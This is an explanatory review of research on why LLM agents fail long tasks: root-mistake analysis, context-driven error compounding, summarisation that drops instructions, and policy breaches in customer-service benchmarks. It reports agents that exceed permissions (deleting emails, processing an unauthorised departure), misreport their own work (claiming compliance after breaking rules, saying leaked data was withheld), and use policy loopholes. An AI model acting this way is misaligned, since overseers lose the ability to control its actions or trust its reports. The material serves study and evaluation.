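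The broad results are more reliable than those for exact categories. When the researchers repeated the classification with a second model, agreement on the family of a mistake was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.64 on root mistakes and consequences, but only 0.30 on the exact category. The tasks involved no customers, so mistakes about what a customer wants could hardly arise, and it is unknown whether reasoning and memory are as prominent among root mistakes in customer service.

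### How to find the root mistake

The most direct method is to check each step of the run against a fixed list of conditions, as the annotators for Rahman and colleagues did. Two people independently looked for the first wrong step, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well on its location (kappa = 0.73). But runs averaged about 30 steps and could reach 200, so checking by hand is too slow for routine use.

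Companies would rather give the record to a language model. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, six leading models did poorly at finding the first mistake. The best found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. The models often came close. GPT-5.5 was exactly right in 21.9% of the software runs and within three steps in 48.7%. On scientific tasks, which averaged only 10 steps, it was exactly right in 63.2% of failed runs, though there were only 38 of them.

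The models were better at telling whether a run had failed at all, but they made different mistakes. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures.

The evidence for customer service is limited. Raj and colleagues tested models on 29 failed τ-bench retail runs from AgentRx, a benchmark for finding the step at which a run critically fails. In one pass through each record, GPT-5.5 found the right step in 9 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 12. These records are short, so length cannot be the only reason the step is hard to find.

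Raj and colleagues suspected that judges stop reading once they have a plausible explanation. Their method, Continual Search, prompts the judge three more times to challenge its answer and examine evidence it has not yet read. On 50 long failed runs, with a median record of 286,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), this raised Opus 4.8's score for naming the root cause from 0.471 to 0.608. Only asking it to reconsider raised the score to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, however, both prompts raised the score from 0.356 to 0.569, so the improvement did not always depend on new evidence.

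On the short AgentRx records, further questions lowered GPT-5.5's correct answers from 9 to 7 and Opus 4.8's from 12 to 11. These differences are too small to mean much alone, but GPT-5.5 also fell from 65 to 55 correct answers on 126 other short runs. More questions can lead a judge that has already read everything to abandon a correct answer.

Even a correct answer to "where is the first mistake?" may not identify the step that decided the outcome. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake. A stronger test is to correct the suspected step, let the agent continue from there and see whether the run now succeeds. Agents vary between attempts, so the tester has to repeat this several times. The effect of the mistake is then

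effect = P(success after correcting the step) − P(success after leaving it as it was)

For Rossi's order, the second probability is 0 after step 8. Replacing the exchange call with a question about other items would make success possible again. Correcting the refused exchange at step 13 would not help, because the order's status was already no longer "delivered". Step 8 is therefore the root mistake, and step 13 is a consequence of it.

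Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, apply a similar idea to τ-bench. They define a "decisive deviation" as the earliest action at which a run leaves a successful course and becomes a failure. In their statistical model, each additional deviation in a write action reduced the odds of success by up to 92% in the airline domain and 96% in retail. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for an agent with an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1), a 92% reduction would leave odds of 0.32 to 1, or a 24% chance. Part of this effect is built into the scoring, because τ-bench compares the final database with the key and a wrong write action normally makes them differ.

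### What locating failures has achieved

Rahman and colleagues used their annotations to train Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters that labels every step of a run as correct or wrong. It first learned from written analyses that matched the human labels, and then from rewards for its own analyses. Most steps are correct, so the reward had to discourage Scout from labeling every step correct. Averaging its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps would have given that strategy a score of 0.5. The researchers multiplied the two accuracies instead, which gave it 0 on a failed run, and added a smaller reward for the right verdict on the whole run.

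Scout located first mistakes better than much larger models, and it could still locate them in scientific tasks, which it was not trained on. Scout was then used to choose the most promising of several finished attempts at the same task. This raised success from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the scientific tasks. The exact size of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 gain is uncertain because 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks needed fixing, according to Terminal-Bench (2026).

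Scout chose among attempts by estimating the probability that each was correct overall, which requires detecting failure but not locating it. These gains therefore do not show that knowing where a mistake occurred helps an agent. Choosing among attempts also does not suit live service, where a company cannot let an agent cancel a customer's flight in five different ways and keep the best result. Stopping the agent at its first mistake would be more useful there. Rahman and colleagues propose this but did not test it in these experiments.

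### When two mistakes would each have been enough

The idea of a single root mistake is hardest to apply when a run contains two mistakes and either would have caused the failure on its own. Mei Davis's order of a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair is an example. The agent can process only the return or the exchange, and must tell her that the return would save her 54.04 and the exchange 41.64.

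In the run that Mishra and colleagues reproduce, the simulated customer asks for "cheaper" versions of the bed and chair, although the script says "cheapest". They mark this as the first error, but it did no harm: the agent found savings of $14.18 and $27.46, which add up to exactly $41.64. The agent then offered to process both the return and the exchange, and after the customer agreed, it returned the bottle. This changed the order's status, so the next call, to the exchange tool, failed. Mishra and colleagues mark that call as a policy violation, but it did no harm either, because returning the bottle was the only write action in the answer key. The agent had reached the correct database state by luck. If it had tried the exchange first, the database would have been wrong.

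The run fails because of the agent's messages, which never mentioned 54.04 and gave the savings on the bed and the chair separately without their sum. Either omission was enough for a score of 0, so the run would still fail if only one were corrected. The test of correcting one step therefore identifies neither omission as a cause, although together they fully explain the result.

The best candidate for the root mistake is an earlier one, the agent's false offer to process both requests, which is neither of the two errors that Mishra and colleagues marked. The agent had already seen that all three items were in one order when it made the offer. If it had explained that only one request was possible, the customer's script would have led her to ask for both amounts. The simulated customer also contributed to the failure, because she asked only what she would save on each exchange. The answer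 key is also strict, since it gives no credit for two correct figures without their total.

A failed run can have more than one root mistake. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong order at step 5 and, while handling an unrelated request, exchanges the wrong item at step 9. Choosing the earliest mistake would select step 5, but correcting that step alone would not save the run. A better rule is to find the smallest set of steps that must all be corrected for the run to succeed, which here is steps 5 and 9.

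*When to Intervene* (2026) allows several error events in one run, each with its own starting point. If an agent recovers from an error and later makes it again, that counts as a new event. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that marking a single first mistake simplifies failures with several causes. In about 43% of the failed runs they studied, they found no single turning point, and the failure built up over several weak decisions.

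## How the agent's own history misleads it

Because an agent rereads its whole record before each step, a wrong statement in that record can influence every later step.

Yao and colleagues saw signs of this in the original ReAct experiments of 2022. They classified by hand 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from ReAct and 50 from the same model reasoning without tools. Reasoning errors caused 47% of the failures with ReAct and 16% of those without tools. Both methods failed on about seven questions in ten, so reasoning errors led to wrong answers on roughly a third of all questions with ReAct and about a ninth without tools. ReAct frequently repeated thoughts and actions, the error described earlier. Tools did help with invented facts, which caused 56% of the failures without tools and none with ReAct.

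The sample was small and the model is long obsolete. Later experiments have confirmed that a model's own output can mislead it and have distinguished several ways this happens.

### Early rules lose influence

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well models obey rules as they do more ordinary work after reading them. The models investigated a simulated server fault. On turn 2 they read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns the user asked for a long incident report, and a program checked it against the rules.

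With Mistral Large 3, the share of reports that obeyed the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while every report included the required incident number. In two of the other three models with detailed data, compliance with prohibitions also fell while compliance with requirements held. The third, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule.

The amount of text in the context predicted these failures, but the number of turns did not. Even the longest conversations had only about 35,000 tokens, well within a modern model's context window (the most text it can process at once), so a larger window would not have helped.

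Gamage attributes the decay to diluted attention, meaning that the model gives the rules less weight as the text grows. The agent's earlier responses may also contribute. Each response that includes the incident number gives the model another example to follow. A response without bullet points doesn't visibly remind the model of the ban, and a response with them gives it an example of breaking the ban.

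Customer-service policies contain many prohibitions, such as the airline's ban on cancelling tickets that do not qualify. It is not known whether the influence of these prohibitions fades at the same rate. Writing a long report pushes an agent towards bullet points more steadily than a normal conversation pushes it towards cancelling a ticket. The agent in this experiment also read its rules from a file during the conversation, whereas τ-bench includes them in the standing instructions, which may give them more weight.

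### Errors that breed errors

To find out why accuracy fell during the running-total exercise described earlier, Sinha and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the model's past answers with wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so a wrong total did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

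The largest models in this test (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all answering without thinking first) were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was entirely correct, so length alone was not a problem for them. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Smaller models lost accuracy from both length and errors.

According to the researchers, developers train language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error. The same tendency helps a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. It also affects how a model reaches its answers. When the researchers removed the written reasoning from earlier turns, models that had been prompted to reason stopped doing so.

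Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation, or that the models may have benefited from starting each turn without their earlier thoughts. Newer Claude models keep their earlier thinking in context, so they would not get that second benefit.

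Asking the models to check their earlier answers did not reliably help. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better, but this exercise requires only the last total, while an agent serving a customer may need a preference or a refusal from twenty steps earlier.

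Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled this effect, with the agent building on or repeating its own mistakes. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which steps in such tasks are wrong.

Planted errors are artificial, but Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a model's real replies in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, as in the "lost in conversation" experiment. They replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again.

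Across five models and 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small rise combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks, which most resemble an agent's work, but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the model needed the code it had already written. On tasks marked only right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) became failures.

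Some of these answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, so the researchers compared answers from the edited history with fresh answers from the unedited one on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B. Answers from the edited history still scored 0.358 higher, so the earlier replies had made the answers worse in those cases.

They then neutralised one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these conversations, there was at least one reply whose removal improved the result. On average, removing a reply made no difference 57.6% of the time and made the result worse 10.8% of the time. How close a reply was to the end hardly affected whether removing it helped, so a program that deletes the oldest replies would often remove the wrong ones.

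### Repeating a call that has just failed

An error message should make an agent less likely to try the same call again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether it does, using six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The measure compares the probability P that the model writes a particular call before and after the record shows that the call has failed:

gain = log P(call before the failure) − log P(call after the failure)

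A positive gain means the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the failed call. The gain was negative for all six models, and on at least 90% of test items. When the models had to choose among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When the models generated text freely, always choosing the most likely token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

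Adding a failed call to the record does two things: it puts the text of the call in front of the model, and it tells the model that the call did not work. Gumaan separated these effects by also testing a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without saying whether it had succeeded:

−gain = effect of the call's text + effect of the error message

The text of the failed call alone accounted for 83% of the damage. The error message had only a small effect. It discouraged repetition in programming tasks and slightly encouraged it in tool calls. So small models repeat a failed call mainly because they copy text already in their context. Telling them not to repeat it did not help, and deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition more common, because the model then had the same context that had produced the call. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the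 effect.

The copying effect weakened as models grew, so these figures are a poor guide to how serious the problem is in large models. Larger models still get stuck, though. In a test reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one unnamed model made the same tool call with identical arguments for at least three consecutive turns in 12.4% of samples, and another did so in 28.9%.

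Skill at choosing tools does not prevent an agent from repeating steps. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) describes a model, Jev-1.13.0, that picked the right tool in all 200 isolated test cases. In ALFWorld's household chores, however, it repeated steps in 44 of 134 tasks and failed 30 of those 44. A step counted as repeated only if the agent had already taken the same action in the same situation at least twice. Repeated steps made up 48% of all steps in the failed tasks.

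*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) also reports a negative correlation (−0.69) between action loops and success. Neither result shows how often loops cause failure, because an agent that doesn't know how to solve a task will probably both repeat itself and fail. Fourteen of the 44 ALFWorld tasks with repeated steps still succeeded.

Some endless loops are caused by the program that calls the model, not by the model itself. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 68 faults across 6,549 agent projects, all in programs that set no firm limit on how often a step could repeat. One program kept requesting a plan from the model until it received one it could parse. An investigator who sees an endless loop should therefore check the program before blaming the model.

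### Choosing the next step without a view of the whole

The loop requires the agent to choose one step at a time, and a step that makes sense on its own can be wrong for the task. For example, exchanging Yusuf Rossi's keyboard was a reasonable way to handle that item but the wrong step for his order as a whole.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in investigations of computer outages. A ReAct agent receives alerts from a large system and searches the system's logs and measurements for the component that caused the outage. The agents often abandoned their plans, repeated tool calls and made syntax errors. The paper calls these controller failures, because the model has to manage the investigation as well as reason about the fault.

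Agents also missed the cause because they never looked at it. In many failed investigations, the agent did not follow a recorded link between the component that raised the alert and the faulty one. Agents seldom ignored relevant evidence once they had retrieved it, so better reasoning about that evidence would have solved only a small part of the problem.

The order of the evidence also affected the diagnosis. When Jha and colleagues rearranged investigations to lead from the symptoms to the cause, without adding any information, the share of incidents that agents diagnosed correctly in most of their runs rose by 14–70%, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that early wrong beliefs persist even when later evidence contradicts them. However, arranging the evidence this way requires knowing the answer, and the order may have hinted at it, so an agent working without the answer could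 not expect the same improvement.

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this persistence "in-context locking", in which an agent holds on to its first assumptions or habits. The paper considers it one of two main causes of failure on very long tasks, along with a lack of basic abilities such as planning or managing memory. In its tests, agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one, an agent moved around a grid and had to work out how each of five symbols affected its score and energy.

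As evidence of locking, the researchers measured the entropy of GLM-4.5's output, which is low when one next token is much more likely than the rest and high when many are plausible. Entropy fell during a run and rose slightly at the end. This fits an agent that has stopped considering alternatives, but entropy would also fall if the agent had learned something and become rightly confident, or if the format of its text repeated and made the next token easier to predict.

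Luo and colleagues' test of task length has a similar weakness. GLM-4.5 earned 34.4% of the available points when the grid had one hidden rule and 5.6% when it had five. They attribute the drop to length, but the added symbols also make it harder to tell which one caused a change.

Their experiments with extra steps offer better evidence that the record itself hurts performance. Allowing GLM-4.5 more steps did not reliably help, and in a simulated genetics laboratory it did best with the smallest allowance, 25 steps. Results improved when the program cleared the conversation near the context limit and prompted the agent to reread its own notes, which let it use the extra steps without keeping the whole record in context.

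### What happens when a program shortens the record

When a conversation grows long, the program around the model replaces most of it with a summary. Developers call this compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), it has become a routine part of long tasks and often happens well before the context window is full.

Compaction lets an agent keep working when it would otherwise run out of context space. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that a compaction tool raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on long programming sessions by 12.3 percentage points, but the gain disappeared when the agent had little time.

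Frequent summaries do little harm to task performance in models with larger windows. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the program summarised the history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 at reproducing research papers with the earliest summaries and about 0.60 when they came at 260,000 tokens or later.

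Summaries of an agent's history preserve rules less well than progress. One of the benchmarks, in which agents rebuild an existing program, has three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. The agents could still do the work because they could reread their code on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

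Summarizing the history is riskier for a customer-service agent than for these programming agents. It can look up an order again after a summary, but the customer's preferences and refusals may exist only in the conversation.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was asked to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its history was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a message told it to continue, without giving permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it.

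In a wider test with histories of about 100,000 tokens, summaries and other ways of shortening the history kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Two of the three main data sets joined unrelated conversations together, which may have made an old instruction look irrelevant. But even in real programming tasks, the methods kept at most 28.6% of the naturally occurring constraints. Wang and colleagues raised retention above 90% by storing the instructions separately and adding them to each summary.

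A summary can also lose the agent's own decisions. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a programming session in which the agent had found a way to do exactly what the user wanted, but had stated its decision to use it only in its private reasoning. After a summary, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. It kept to its decision in all 15 reruns from the same point without the summary.

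They also tried their own method, which keeps every message word for word and lists every tool call. With it, the agent followed its earlier decision about twice as often as with the standard summary. The method still did better when the agent couldn't see its earlier reasoning, because the agent's messages and actions also reflected what it had decided. This is a single case, but it explains how a summary can contain the right facts and still lead the agent to depart from its decision.

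Summaries can also add false information. Woolford and Suzuki cite research in which an agent's summaries contained approvals that nobody had given, and the agent then took unauthorised actions. An agent that is still waiting for a customer's confirmation could make the same mistake.

### Do written thoughts guide the actions?

Salle and colleagues also removed the agent's earlier reasoning before summarising. This lowered GPT-5.4's score for reproducing papers from 0.59 to 0.43, but did not lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. The result is tentative because the test used only three papers, with two runs of each, but it suggests that models differ in how much they rely on their earlier reasoning.

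An older objection is that these thoughts hardly matter. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, changed the worked examples in ReAct's prompts and measured success in ALFWorld. In one version they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, and in another they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase with no information about the task. They also tried examples of a different kind of chore from the one in the test.

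| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced with a stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Both examples show a different chore | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct succeeded mostly because the models imitated examples that closely resembled the task, not because of the content of the thoughts or their position between actions. They also found that 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took directly after a thought were invalid.

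The last row of the table strongly supports the point about imitation. The evidence that the content of the thoughts does not matter is weaker, because Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models with standard prompts, lost almost half its successes when the thoughts became meaningless. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each attempted only 60 tasks, so a difference of ten percentage points is six tasks. With the thoughts moved to the start, the model still has a plan to follow, so the improvement in the GPT models is evidence against mixing thoughts with actions but not against thinking first.

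Little of this applies directly to models that developers have since trained to reason. These models can call functions using tool descriptions, without worked examples to imitate. Thinking also improves their results. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up many numbers in a single turn, even very large models could not reliably add more than six without writing out their reasoning. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176.

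It is still unclear whether a particular thought determines the action that follows it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists "action mismatch" as one type of agent failure, in which the agent does something that contradicts the intention it has just written down. An agent can therefore state a rule correctly in its reasoning and break it in the next tool call.

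## Failing to follow written policies

An agent follows a policy when it takes only actions that the rules allow and completes every step that they require. An agent can break a rule and still pass a τ-bench task, for example by returning Mei Davis's water bottle without confirmation. It can also follow every rule and still fail, for example if it misreads a product list and offers the wrong lamp, and the customer accepts it.

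Policies are harder to follow than most instructions. The ban on bullet points in Gamage's experiment applied to the whole report, and the model needed no outside information to obey it. A rule such as "cancel only if the customer booked within the past 24 hours" applies to only some tickets, and the agent has to look up a record to find out which. The agent also has to refuse the customer it is talking to when a request breaks the company's policy.

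In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) calculated that procedural requirements, such as identifying the customer or getting consent, make up 67.4% of the written airline policy in τ²-bench, 98.0% of the telecom policy and practically all of the retail policy. A score based on the final database can miss breaches of many of these requirements.

### Rules in code and rules in text

Software enforces some of a company's rules, such as the ban on exchanging an undelivered order, but others exist only as text in the agent's instructions. The airline's baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin class, but Yao and colleagues relied on the agent to enter the number of bags the customer must pay for. If the agent misreads the allowance, the booking goes through at the wrong price without an error message.

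A tool that rejects a forbidden call protects the company's records, but the agent has still tried to break a rule. τ-bench does not count such attempts because they leave the database unchanged. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, counts them as breaches. Counting them gives a better idea of what the agent would do with a tool that lacked the check.

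### Removing the policy from the prompt

Yao and colleagues reran the τ-bench tasks without the written policy in the prompt to find out how much agents relied on it. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Retail, with policy | Retail, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

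Without the written policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell by only 4.4 percentage points in retail but by two-thirds in the airline domain. The retail rules are close to common sense, so an agent that has never read them will often do the right thing, but it could not guess the airline's baggage allowances or cancellation conditions. GPT-3.5 did almost as badly on airline tasks with the policy as without it, which suggests that it could not apply complicated rules.

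The small drop in retail does not show that agents can do without a retail policy, because the tool descriptions repeat some of the rules and an agent would not have lost points if it stopped asking customers for confirmation.

Even with the policy, GPT-4o did worse on the airline tasks than the do-nothing agent described earlier. Without the policy, its score fell to 10.8%, probably largely because it granted requests that it had no rule against. If so, agents help by default, and the rules that most need testing are those a sensible outsider would not expect.

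### Six kinds of breach

The table sorts breaches by what the agent does wrong. The examples are illustrations based on the benchmarks' rules.

| Breach | Example | Does the final database show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored precondition | The agent cancels a ticket because the customer says she booked it this morning, without looking up the booking | Only if she was wrong |
| Wrong order | A phone-support agent tries a later repair before the diagnostic step that should come first | Often not |
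| Misapplied condition | The agent charges a customer for a bag that her membership tier includes | Yes |
| Missing confirmation | The agent returns an item without listing the details and getting a yes | No |
| Giving way to pressure | The agent refuses a forbidden flight change twice, then makes it when the customer describes a family emergency | Yes |
| Wrongful refusal | The agent turns down a cabin upgrade that the policy allows | Yes |

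Forgetting a rule in a long conversation can lead to any of these failures. How common each one is depends on the policy. Kang and colleagues found that requirements with a fixed order make up 54.0% of the telecom policy but 4.7% of the airline policy and 3.6% of the retail policy, so doing steps in the wrong order is mainly a risk in technical support.

A customer's confirmation does not make an action permissible, so the agent still has to work out whether the rules allow it. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, checks the business outcome separately from the rules on order, permission and confirmation. When its simulated customer confirms a draft, the confirmation establishes only that the details match what the customer wants.

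A message that sounds authoritative can also pressure an agent into breaking policy. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests agents on office work under a standing company handbook. In one task, such a message prompts the agent to process an employee's departure, but the sender lacks the authority that the handbook requires, so the agent should stop and refer the matter to a human. In every trial that the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 instead filed the ticket, revoked the employee's access, requested final pay, announced the departure on Slack and updated the staff list. It had already retrieved every fact it needed to make the right decision.

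### Correct results that hide a breach

Suppose an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks to cancel a reservation she says she made this morning. If the agent cancels without checking the booking time, it will still reach the correct database state if she is telling the truth. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a near miss, because the agent skipped a required check and got the right result by luck.

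Their test asks whether the agent had the facts it needed before each write action. A write action w is adequately informed if

for every fact the rules require, some read action that returns this fact comes before w

To apply the test, a program checks each write action in a finished conversation. It runs code containing the rules for that action and notes which records the code has to look up. It then searches the earlier part of the conversation for the same lookup or an equivalent one. For example, listing all the customer's reservations with full details is equivalent to looking up a single reservation. If the program finds neither, it reports a near miss.

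Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, with 200 conversations for each model. Near misses occurred in 8–17% of the runs that included a write action and ended in the correct state, depending on the model. One of the researchers labelled about 400 conversations by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels perfectly, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex raised many false alarms.

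A near miss is a real error by the standard set out earlier, because the agent had a tool that could check the customer's claim and did not use it. The harm depends on whether customers are honest. Rabinovich and colleagues give the example of a clinic where gold members pay less. When a patient mentions being a gold member while booking an appointment, almost all agents calculate the price without checking the membership. This does no harm if the patient is honest, and a benchmark with only honest patients records a success. In live service, anyone who noticed that agents don't check could falsely claim the discount.

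The method detects only missing lookups, so an agent that skips a confirmation or reveals private information can still get a clean result. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes a broader tool, AgentPex, which extracts rules from the agent's instructions and checks the full record of a run against them.

Correct results hide unsafe steps outside customer service too. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants on 100 everyday tasks based on patterns in more than 10 million real requests. The agent gets a short request and a workspace that typically holds 188 files, some out of date or misleading. A language model grades most of the tasks against a list of criteria, some for correctness and others for safety, such as keeping private details out of a message.

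In ShellBench results for 19 models, agents met every correctness criterion in 40,871 of 84,600 attempts, but 4,560 of these (11.2%) failed a safety criterion. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced the first results in November, covering 12 of the models and 53,100 attempts. *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported 2,589 safety failures among the 26,151 otherwise correct attempts in those results, or 9.9%.

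The share of correct attempts that failed a safety criterion varies widely between models, and ability does not fully explain the differences. The rate was 4.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 23.0% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Luna passed the fewest tasks, but its rate was only 7.9%, compared with 14.2% for the much more capable Claude Opus 5.5.

These figures do not measure whether agents follow a written policy, because ShellBench gives them a request without one. Many of the criteria describe precautions that a careful assistant would take without being asked, and an agent can fail some of them by leaving something out. The most frequently failed criterion required a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and 646 of 846 attempts failed it. In another task, 340 of 846 attempts failed a criterion against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the release of charges from the wrong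 month, though no money moved.

The grading is also uncertain. Human annotators who checked a sample of the safety verdicts agreed with only 10 of the judge's 17 fails and overturned 3 of its 84 passes. Passes are far more common than fails, so even a small share of wrong passes could hide many real failures. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 11.2%.

Agents' own reports cannot replace such checks. In *HANDBOOK.md*, nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. TinyFish's *It did the job perfectly and leaked anyway* tested three agents in 12 realistic scenarios. In one run, the agent noted in its reasoning that internal risk flags must not reach the customer, sent them anyway and then reported that it had withheld them. In a delivery scenario, two of the models completed the task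 correctly in every run but never safely.

### Keeping the rules and finishing the job

CRM-Agent-Bench gives recent figures for agents that must meet both demands at once. It has 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, travel and payments. Each task has its own checks, which may cover the actions taken, their order, the reply to the customer, the final records and anything the agent must not do. The agent passes a task only if it meets every check.

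In one run, the agent checked out a customer's $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was correct, and it made the right calls in the right order. Only the check on the final records caught the mistake, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

The 16 systems tested passed between 64.32% and 83.60% of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B tied for last. These rates cover all the tasks, most of which contain no explicit prohibition, so they don't measure policy adherence.

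The 165 tasks that contain a prohibition are more informative about adherence. The agents broke no prohibition in 91.2% of their attempts at these tasks but fully passed only 66.8%. In 644 of the 876 failed attempts, the agent broke no prohibition but failed to do the permitted part of the job correctly. The pass rate on tasks without prohibitions was 82.1%, though the two sets of tasks may also differ in other ways.

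The 91.2% figure somewhat overstates how well the agents follow policies. An agent can avoid a forbidden action because it understood the rule, because it got stuck first, or because the program never offered it the tool. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the check cannot distinguish these cases. A company that tracks only breaches would therefore rate an agent that does very little the highest.

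### A route that the airline's rules left open

A case from November 2025 shows that it can be unclear whether an agent has broken a policy. In one of the τ²-bench airline tasks, a customer in difficulty wants to change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The policy does not allow this, and the answer key requires the agent to refuse. But according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*, the policy also lets customers upgrade the cabin on any reservation, including basic economy. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed upgrading the ticket first and then changing the flights, since tickets in the higher cabin can be changed.

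The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic disagreed, calling the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" in its launch announcement, as quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The company's more detailed system card, however, describes the route as a loophole, according to passages reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model did not count cancelling and rebooking as a modification, and says the behaviour seemed to come from empathy with users in difficult circumstances.

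The agent's actions can be seen as good service because the text of the policy allowed each one at the moment the agent would take it. The customer pays for a better ticket and gets what that ticket includes, and a helpful human employee might well suggest the same thing. The benchmark's history also supports this reading. In the 2024 paper, Yao and colleagues illustrate the airline domain with a customer who wants to change a basic economy flight. The correct response is to refuse the change and propose cancelling and rebooking, which is close to what the system card lists as a loophole.

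Those who think the agent broke the rule can point to the rule's purpose. An airline that sells a cheap ticket on the condition that its flights stay fixed presumably wants them to stay fixed. If every agent offers an upgrade so that customers can change their flights, the condition amounts to a fee. The objection would be stronger if the agent moved the customer back to basic economy afterwards, since the upgrade would then serve only to get around the rule. The model's apparent motive is also a concern, because if distress prompts it to search for exceptions, customers with identical tickets will get different treatment depending on how they tell their story.

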